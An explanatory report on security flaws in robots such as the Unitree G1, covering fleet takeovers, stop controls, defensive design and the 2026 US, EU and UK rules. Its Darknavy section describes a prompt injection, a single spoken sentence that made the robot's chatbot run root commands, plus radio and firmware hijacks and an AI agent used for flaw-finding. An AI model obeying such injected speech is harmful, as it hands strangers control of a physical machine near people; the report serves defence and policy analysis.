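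Disabling robots is the easiest attack to carry out on a whole fleet, because the same command works on every robot whatever its surroundings. The example that Makris and Finisterre published for UniPwn just reboots the robot. Rebooting 1,000 robots in a theme park could stop part of the business, and the attacker could demand money to stop the attack. Researchers built ransomware for Universal Robots' industrial arms as early as 2020.

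Switching off some robots is dangerous. The 2026 study also covered the HOBOT S7 Pro, a window-cleaning robot that holds on by suction and accepted Bluetooth commands without a login. The researchers conclude that an attacker up to about 70 metres away could turn off the suction while the robot was on a window. They also found that strangers could send motor commands over Bluetooth to the Hypershell X, a motorised exoskeleton that helps people walk. They suspected that the exoskeleton had a programming error that might reverse its motors, but did not confirm this with a working attack.

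Deliberately hurting people with many robots at once is much harder. A person can steer one robot by watching its camera feed, but not a thousand. If a thousand humanoids walked forward together, most would probably bump into furniture or fall over. This limit may not last, because an intruder with root access could install software that finds people in the camera feed. Nobody has demonstrated such an attack with even a small group of robots.

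### The Darknavy demonstrations

The best evidence that an intruder can turn a humanoid robot against people comes from Darknavy. GEEKCON (2025), the honour roll of an event Darknavy organises, lists an award to two Darknavy employees, Shipei Qu and Zikai Xu, for remotely hijacking robots through several previously unknown flaws. The award is therefore not an independent check.

According to the talk abstract, the voice attack used a single spoken or typed sentence to make the G1's chatbot run system commands with root access. This technique, called prompt injection, works because the language model behind the chatbot can treat a stranger's words as legitimate instructions. The attacker needs no password or radio equipment and only has to be close enough to talk to the robot.

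The voice takeover is well supported, but the claim that one robot infected another comes from secondhand press accounts. Neither the honour roll nor the abstract mentions it. The account of the punch that knocked a dummy to the ground also comes from the press.

*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes a similar takeover, in which Qu hacked a Unitree humanoid in front of a reporter for the Chinese business news service Yicai. After about a minute, the light on its head turned from blue to red and the robot stopped responding to its controller. It then rushed towards the reporter, swinging its fist. Xiao said the attackers first take control remotely and then bypass the official controller to drive the motors directly.

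The team also found a flaw in the radio link between the G1 and its handheld controller. According to heise, the link has no encryption, and its only check is a code short enough to guess by trying every value. In a recorded demonstration, the team steered a G1 without ever having touched it or known its pairing password. Unitree replied that it could fix the flaw only in the next generation of hardware. If so, nearly all existing G1s will remain vulnerable to this attack, though an attacker has to be within radio range.

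Unitree is not the only maker with such problems. Xiao told Yicai that his team took control of a robot dog from another Chinese company, Deep Robotics, in an hour.

### Which limits can software lift?

An intruder can change some of what the G1 does, but not its hardware. The robot is about 1.3 metres tall and, according to Laflamme, weighs about 41 kilograms. Unitree advertises a walking speed of about 2 metres per second, an arm payload of 2 to 3 kilograms and a battery life of about two hours.

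| Limit | What sets it | Can an intruder with root access lift it? |
|---|---|---|
| Collision detection | Software | Yes, according to Laflamme |
| Movements locked on the cheaper G1 Air | Software | Yes, Darknavy did |
| Top speed | Software, then motor power and balance | Partly |
| Arm payload | Mainly motor strength | Hardly |
| Mass and height | The body | No |
| Battery life | The battery | No |

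Unitree locks certain movements on the G1 Air and had hidden the code for the lock in a custom virtual machine, a program that runs its own private instruction set. Xiao's team needed two weeks to reverse-engineer it. They then altered the firmware to unlock the movements and made the robot throw hard punches at a dummy when it heard a codeword. The lock kept the cheap G1 Air from competing with Unitree's more expensive models, but it was never a reliable safety feature.

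*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, explains that attacks on the program that moves a robot's joints are dangerous because this program sits below the planning software. An intruder who controls the joint program can produce abnormal movements or overload the motors while the planning software appears to work normally.

Even intact safety software has gaps. In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) made a real G1 collide with obstacles without hacking it, by giving it ordinary-looking tasks in an unsafe order.

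The robot's weight and speed limit the harm it can do by walking into someone. A 41-kilogram G1 moving at 2 metres per second has about 80 joules of kinetic energy, as much as if it had been dropped from 20 centimetres. That can knock a child over or break a wrist, but it is far below the energy of a moving car. A G1 that topples onto someone may do more damage, because the fall releases about 200 joules if its centre of mass drops by half a metre.

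Qiao mentions two accidents that give some idea of the danger, but does not attribute either to hackers. An employee at a company that Xu did not name injured a foot, and in August 2025 a robot dog slammed into children at a conference in Beijing. Blind spots can also make robot dogs clumsy. Posch writes that Benn Jordan gave up on using a Unitree dog to guard his chickens because its laser scanner sits below the head and misses much of what is behind it.

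An attack on a G1 also ends when the battery runs out, after about two hours of activity, unless someone recharges the robot without realising it has been hacked. Robot vacuums return to their docks by themselves, so an intruder could keep using one for months. The 4NE1 Gen 3.5, a larger humanoid from the German company Neura Robotics, can carry 100 kilograms and runs for six to eight hours on batteries that people can swap without shutting it down, according to TechSpot's *Qualcomm's humanoid robot demo went hilariously wrong* (2026).

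### Why an emergency stop may not work

People standing near a hijacked robot will want to switch it off. The *G1 User Manual* from MYBOTSHOP, a German distributor, tells users to learn the emergency stop before turning the robot on. The usual method is a two-button combination on the handheld controller, which puts the robot into damping mode. In this mode, the joints resist being moved but no longer hold the robot up.

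The controller's stop buttons work only if the controller sends a radio signal, a program on the robot receives it, and the motion software obeys it. An intruder with root access can alter or delete either program. In the Yicai demonstration, the robot stopped responding to its controller before it attacked, so the stop buttons would presumably have failed too.

A separate stop device may not solve the problem. RoboSavvy's *Unitree G1 Remote Emergency Stop* describes an add-on with a range of about 100 metres that also triggers the stop if it loses contact with the robot for more than two seconds. This helps if the ordinary controller fails or its battery runs out. But the device stops the G1 by putting it into damping mode, and if that command passes through the robot's own software, as seems likely, an intruder could block it too.

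Some other robots have different stop controls. On Unitree's older Go1, according to Weston Robot, holding the "off" button for a second cuts power to the motors and the robot drops to the ground. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* describes a robot dog with a large stop button on its rear that disables control of the joints, though the company warns that the robot may travel up to about a metre before it stops. Both designs are safer against an intruder if the stop circuit works independently of the main computer, but neither guide states that it does. Someone pressing a button on the body also has to get close to a robot that may be kicking.

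As a last resort, the owner can switch off the battery. The University of Melbourne's *Operation Basics*, a laboratory guide to a Unitree dog, tells users to lock the joints first and then press the battery button twice, holding it longer the second time. An intruder probably can't block this button from the main computer, but it is hard to press while the robot is moving.

An accident in August 2026 showed how difficult it can be to stop a humanoid robot. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) reports that a humanoid at the World Robot Conference in Beijing apparently lost its remote-control connection, fell on its back and thrashed its arms and legs. Several engineers tried to hold it down and struggled to switch it off. The incident was a malfunction rather than an attack, and the people around the robot were professionals.

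Stopping a humanoid robot can be dangerous even when the stop works. Unlike a robot vacuum, which stays where it is when it loses power, a humanoid has to fall or sink to the floor, and someone may be underneath. When Neura's humanoid collapsed on stage next to an executive of the chip company Qualcomm, Qualcomm said the robot had carried out its "safe-collapse" sequence as designed.

### Do AI agents make these flaws cheaper to find?

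AI agents probably find flaws in robots faster than human experts do, though the best-known study overstates the difference. In that study, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used Alias's AI agent to test the Hookii mower, the Hypershell exoskeleton and the HOBOT window cleaner. The agent found 38 flaws in about seven hours, and the team estimates that experts would have needed 33.

The mower is the clearest example of what an agent can do. The agent found a debugging service that gave root access to anyone on the local network. On the robot it found credentials that every Hookii mower shares, and used them to connect to the company's broker, which still had its default administrator password. The agent listed 267 connected mowers and confirmed that it could send commands to any of them. In the formula's terms, the researchers measured the number of robots online and tested their access to the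 command channel, but they did not drive strangers' mowers.

The comparison with human experts is weaker. The times are approximate and don't come from a controlled experiment, and human operators guided the agent throughout. The paper also gives two different estimates of how long these flaws would have taken to find before, months in one place and 33 hours for experts in another. An outside human team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours, which suggests the estimate in hours is more realistic.

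Most of the flaws were also simple, such as missing logins and default passwords, and a competent human would have found them quickly. Harder targets took longer. Laflamme, one of the study's co-authors, spent about three months on the G1 EDU. AI models have improved a good deal since the study appeared in March 2026, so an agent might now speed up that kind of work too.

The biggest change is in how many products one person can examine. At the study's pace of a little over two hours per robot, ten agents could check a hundred models in about a day, if someone bought the robots and supervised the work. That person would also need less training, as the DJI Romo case showed. An obscure lawnmower with a few hundred units used to be safe partly because no expert would spend a week looking for its flaws, and that protection is disappearing.

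Manufacturers can use the same agents before they sell a robot, and they have advantages over attackers, such as access to the source code and the ability to repair a whole fleet at once. But when the researchers tried to report the exoskeleton's flaws, its manufacturer, Hypershell, replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports". The researchers consider the CVE system ineffective and decided not to request CVE numbers for any of the 38 flaws, so owners have no public record to check.

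Alias has also tested a G1 and a Hookii mower running its Robot Immune System, which combines ordinary protections with an AI agent that watches for attacks. According to *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), the system flagged an intrusion on the G1 in under 8 seconds, and the robot kept working. It flagged one on the mower in under 12 seconds, and the mower stopped safely.

If these results hold up, such a guard could stop a worm that needs minutes for each new robot, because R would fall close to zero. It would be less useful against a robot already next to someone, since a G1 can walk about 16 metres in 8 seconds. An intruder with root access might also switch the guard off if it runs on the robot's own computer.

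The evidence is thin so far. Alias sells the product it tested, the tests covered only two robots, and the paper attributes all 38 flaws to the mower, although the original study found only nine of them there. The figures for attack deserve more confidence than those for defence, because it is easy to check whether the mower accepted a command. To show that a guard works, someone other than Alias would have to attack it with methods its designers had not seen.

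## Which technical measures and laws would make takeover harder?

Known technical measures would prevent most of the takeovers found so far. Most of these measures protect owners from strangers, and only a few restrict the manufacturer or a government that can give the manufacturer orders. European and British laws require robots to be reasonably secure, while the United States barred new foreign-made models in July 2026 regardless of their security.

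### Pairing and ownership

Unitree gave each G1 its own Bluetooth key, but its cloud service unlocked the keys for any account holder. A safer design pairs the phone and robot without a server. The maker prints a secret code on the robot, perhaps under the battery, and the owner's phone scans it during set-up. The phone and robot then use the code to agree on an encryption key without sending the code by radio. The smart-home standard Matter works roughly this way.

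The robot should also require someone to press a button on its body before it accepts a new phone or Wi-Fi network. Most hijacked robots couldn't press the button on another robot, so a worm like UniPwn would normally stop at the first machine. A humanoid might manage it, but the worm would spread much more slowly. The factory has to give each robot a separate code, some owners will lose theirs, and setting up forty robots in a laboratory will be tedious. Even with these protections, the robot must treat a Wi-Fi name as plain text instead of running it as a command, which takes almost no effort.

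To defend against attacks over the internet, the server has to check which robot each credential belongs to. Most of the added work is testing that older robots still function under the stricter rule. A maker could also limit how many robots one credential can contact, since no customer needs to reach thousands. Such a limit would have cut off the DJI Romo owner Sammy Azdoufal early, even without the ownership check.

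The internal bus also needs authentication. The DDS standard has an optional security extension that makes each program prove its identity before it can send messages. Enabling it would stop someone on the same Wi-Fi network from commanding a Go2 or G1. The extension adds some processing time, and laboratories that write their own programs would have to manage the keys.

These measures also work against a foreign intelligence agency that has to break in, but not against the maker, which prints the codes and writes the server's rules.

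### Updates that a maker cannot secretly alter

Requiring signed updates stops strangers who lack the maker's private key from installing their own. Requiring the owner's consent as well mainly lets a cautious owner wait a few weeks to see whether others report problems. But some owners will never agree, and their unrepaired robots could infect other robots nearby. Robots could install security fixes automatically and ask before installing anything else, though the maker would decide what counts as a security fix.

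A public log of updates would restrict the maker more. The robot would install an update only if the file's hash appeared in the log, whose entries anyone could read and nobody could change. The maker could still send harmful software, but even an update sent to a single laboratory would leave a record that researchers could find. Google keeps such a log for its Pixel phones.

Robots could also require a second signature from an independent organisation in another country, so a government would have to compel both signatories. Urgent fixes would then take longer, and someone would have to pay the second signatory to examine the code.

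### Limits outside the main computer's control

The G1's motion computer handles both the network and the motors. A safer robot would have a second, much simpler computer, with no network connection, between the main computer and the motors. It would block any movement command from the main computer that exceeded fixed limits on speed or force. If changing those limits required a cable, neither a remote attacker nor an over-the-air update could remove them.

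Choosing the limits is harder for a humanoid than for a factory arm. A robot catching itself after a stumble may move its leg as fast as one that is kicking, so limits strict enough to make it harmless might also make it fall. Universities would object to the limits because they buy these robots partly to command the joints directly. A physical switch for developer mode could let them keep doing so.

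A stop button should act on the motors through its own circuit, independent of any software, so that it works against any intruder, including the maker, if someone is close enough to press it. To soften a humanoid's fall, the circuit could short the motor windings, which makes the joints resist movement. A shutter can similarly block a camera, and a switch can disconnect a camera or microphone.

A robot that works without the cloud doesn't need the broker that remote attackers abuse, and its maker has little data to hand over to a government. The owner drives the robot over the local network and installs signed updates from a USB stick, but can't drive it from another city or use a chatbot that runs on a server.

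A free program called Valetudo replaces the cloud service on some robot vacuums, but owners often have to exploit a security flaw to install it. Fixing that flaw makes owners safer from strangers, but it also blocks this way of installing Valetudo and so makes them more dependent on the maker.

| Measure | Effect on a stranger | Effect on the maker, or a government that gives it orders | Main cost |
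|---|---|---|---|
| Individual keys and a button press at pairing | Stops most takeovers over Bluetooth | None | Less convenient set-up |
| Ownership checks in the cloud | Stops one credential from reaching a whole fleet | None | Testing with older robots |
| Signed updates | Stops altered updates, unless the signing key is stolen | None | Guarding the key |
| Owner consent and a public log | Little | Makes secret changes to one robot harder | Slower fixes |
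| Separate motor controller | Limits physical harm, not spying | The same, if changing the limits requires a cable | Extra hardware, less agile robots |
| Hardware stop | Ends movement if someone is nearby | The same | The robot may fall |
| Operation without the cloud | Removes the route through the broker | Removes live access and most stored data, but not control of updates | No remote driving, fewer features |

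The first two measures would have prevented the largest takeovers of 2025 and 2026, and they are also among the cheapest.

### The American ban on new foreign-made robots

On July 28, 2026, the FCC, the US communications regulator, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the list cannot get it. The FCC cannot extend the list on its own initiative, so it acted on a determination by national security agencies that the White House had convened.

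The determination gives two reasons: dependence on foreign suppliers and the risk of spying or remote takeover. According to National Law Review, it cites three examples as evidence of the second: the Go1's tunnel, UniPwn, and an early-2026 flaw that exposed thousands of home robots, evidently made by DJI.

According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a covered robot moves on the ground, works at a distance from its operator and weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg) including any dock. It also has a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls it. Humanoids, robot dogs and delivery robots qualify, and the FCC has confirmed that robot vacuums and lawnmowers can too. In August it added that warehouse vehicles may count even if they follow fixed paths, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC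 Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). The FCC's definition excludes cars, trains, medical devices and fixed industrial arms, and drones have their own entry on the list.

A robot counts as foreign-produced unless it is made in the United States and American parts account for more than 65% of its component costs. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. A robot that meets both conditions needs no exemption from the list.

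The listing does not name Unitree or single out China, although the headlines of Axios' *Trump administration bans Chinese hardware with eye on AI race* (2026) and The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* suggest otherwise. It applies equally to a Swedish lawnmower or an American company's vacuum built abroad. The lack of a named company matters for robots already on sale. FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026) describes the FCC's move in June to bar imports of older, previously approved models from companies it names on the list. The FCC says its rules for named companies do not apply to the robot entry, because that entry names no company.

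### Exemptions and robots already on sale

Makers of foreign-produced robots can apply to the Pentagon for a Conditional Approval. The application must describe the company's owners and suppliers, the origin of the robot's design and software, and a plan to move production to the United States, with figures for hiring and investment. Applications are due by January 1, 2028.

The Swedish company Husqvarna received the first approval, for its lawnmowers, on September 9. By late October the Pentagon had approved robots from at least seven companies, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026). Four of the companies are American, and the others are from Sweden, India and South Korea. Dreid's *FCC Adds Exemptions To Drone, Router, Robotics Bans* (2026) reported further exemptions in November.

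Owners can keep using their robots, and shops can keep importing and selling any model the FCC authorised before the listing. The FCC (2026) adds that the measure does not affect federal government purchases.

The listing alone would have made these older robots less secure, because a rule in force since December 2025 bars makers from modifying equipment on the Covered List, even to fix a security flaw. On the day of the listing, the FCC therefore waived the rule for software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers. *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (FCC, 2026) allows these updates until at least January 1, 2029. If the FCC let the waiver lapse, American law would stop Unitree from fixing security flaws in robots that American customers already own.

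Hardware changes need a separate waiver. The FCC granted the first one for a robot in October, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*. It went to Intel for factory robots, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*. This restriction could affect the G1, because Unitree says it can fix the radio link to the handheld controller only in its next generation of hardware. That generation would probably count as a new model, so Americans might be able to buy only the G1 with the flaw.

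### China's objection

China's Ministry of Commerce objected that the FCC's measures are presented as neutral but "in substance discriminate and suppress Chinese enterprises and products". Asked about this in ChinaTalk's *FCC's Adam Chan on the New Robot Rule* (2026), Adam Chan, national security counsel to the FCC's chairman, replied that the rule targets no country and does not prevent Unitree from opening a factory in the United States.

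Chan is right about the text of the rule, but the ministry has a point about its effect. Chinese companies shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoids in early 2026, according to TechNode, so any ban on foreign-made humanoids falls mainly on them. Chan himself expects few foreign companies to reach the 65% threshold quickly. None of the first seven companies approved is Chinese, though it is unclear whether any Chinese company had applied.

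### Bills in Congress

Since the FCC's measure doesn't restrict federal purchases, Congress is considering separate limits on them. *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026) reports that on July 22 the House of Representatives narrowly passed its version of the annual defence bill, which would ban the military from using Chinese robots. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate on its version failed on July 14 after Democrats objected to the war with Iran and the level of spending, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) shows that the House bill and the Senate committee's version were still separate texts in mid-October.

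Another bill, the American Security Robotics Act, would stop federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots made by companies from hostile countries. In December 2025, members of Congress asked the Pentagon to add Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies. That list restricts the Pentagon's own contracts but doesn't prevent universities or families from buying Unitree's robots.

### European and British product rules

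European Union law sets requirements for robots regardless of where they come from. These requirements generally apply to every unit that reaches the market after the start date, even if the model is older.

Since August 1, 2025, rules under the Radio Equipment Directive have required internet-connected wireless devices to protect networks and personal data. A robot that gives root access to anyone with a shared Bluetooth key arguably does neither. UniPwn became public seven weeks after the rules took effect, so Unitree may have been breaking them with the robots it was then shipping to Europe. However, makers can often certify their own products, and authorities may not look closely until someone publishes a flaw.

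The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 goes further. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send the authorities a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The duty covers products already on sale, but it applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the owner's permission. Of the cases described so far, the Ecovacs hijackings come closest to meeting that condition. UniPwn and the Shark flaw would probably not have triggered the duty, because researchers demonstrated them on robots they had permission to test.

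The Act's main requirements start on December 11, 2027. Makers may not sell products with known exploitable flaws. They must prevent unauthorized access and normally provide security updates for at least five years. Consumer products should install those updates automatically by default, with a way to opt out. The Act also covers cloud services that a product needs to work, so it would apply to message brokers like DJI's and SharkNinja's. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

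Physical danger falls mainly under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027. The regulation probably covers humanoids and robot dogs, but excludes ordinary household appliances such as robot vacuums. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard. The phrase "third parties" suggests that this requirement is meant for attacks by outsiders, not by the maker. Most machines also need an emergency stop, and makers must enable a log of safety software loaded onto a machine after its sale, which could help investigators trace a harmful update.

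Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, in force since April 2024, requires each consumer device to have its own password or one that the user sets. Makers must also publish a contact for security reports and state how long they will provide updates. The law rules out a root password shared across devices, like Yarbo's, and would have required Unitree to publish a security contact, which it apparently lacked in May 2025. But the password rule does not cover cryptographic keys, so it would not have prevented UniPwn.

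None of these rules would have stopped the Chinese, British or American government from compelling a maker to send an altered update.

### Would the import ban have prevented the known takeovers?

The ban will probably reduce imports. Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States fell by 60% to 70% in a year after the FCC listed DJI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban*. Fewer imports would make the country less dependent on foreign makers but wouldn't make the remaining robots harder to hack.

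The Shark flaw came from a badly written rule on the servers of a Massachusetts company, so building the vacuums there would not have fixed it. Ghost Robotics, another American company, sold a military robot dog that did not check who was sending it commands. A robot with either flaw could pass the test for domestic products, because the test measures the cost of parts and does not cover passwords, keys or servers.

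The Pentagon could use the approval process to demand better security, and some approvals require further vetting of the product. But according to National Law Review, the process focuses more on manufacturing commitments than on technical audits. Chan said he understood that the government does not want to grant broad exemptions to companies that continue to manufacture abroad, even if they pose no major cybersecurity risk.

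The ban is better suited to the threat from makers and governments, though it matches that threat only roughly. Sidley points out that the domestic test does not depend on where a company designs its robots. Unitree could assemble robots in Ohio from mostly American parts, stay off the list and still write every update in Hangzhou. A robot built in Sweden counts as foreign even if no hostile government has any power over its maker.

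The ban's defenders reasonably reply that a security test can examine only a robot's current software, which the maker can replace next month. Over a robot's lifetime, the test result therefore matters less than which company can send updates and which government can give that company orders. American courts and regulators can make SharkNinja repair its servers, but they have much less power over a company in Hangzhou.

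Acting before people depend on the robots is also cheaper. Chan recalls that American phone networks had to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment after relying on it for years, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots?* makes the same comparison. Chan adds that robots go out of date quickly, so a ban on new models gradually changes what people use without a sudden shutdown. He defends the rule's bluntness by arguing that a list of named companies would turn into "whack-a-mole".

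This is a convincing case for restricting robots whose updates a hostile government could control, but a less convincing one for restricting robots from every country. The US Commerce Department's rule for connected cars, which Sidley calls the closest comparison, is based on links to China or Russia rather than where the cars are made. A similar rule for robots could be based on who signs the updates and who runs the servers. Companies might hide such links, but they can also lie about where they manufacture. Chan says the FCC recently found a drone company that had apparently claimed falsely to manufacture in the United States.
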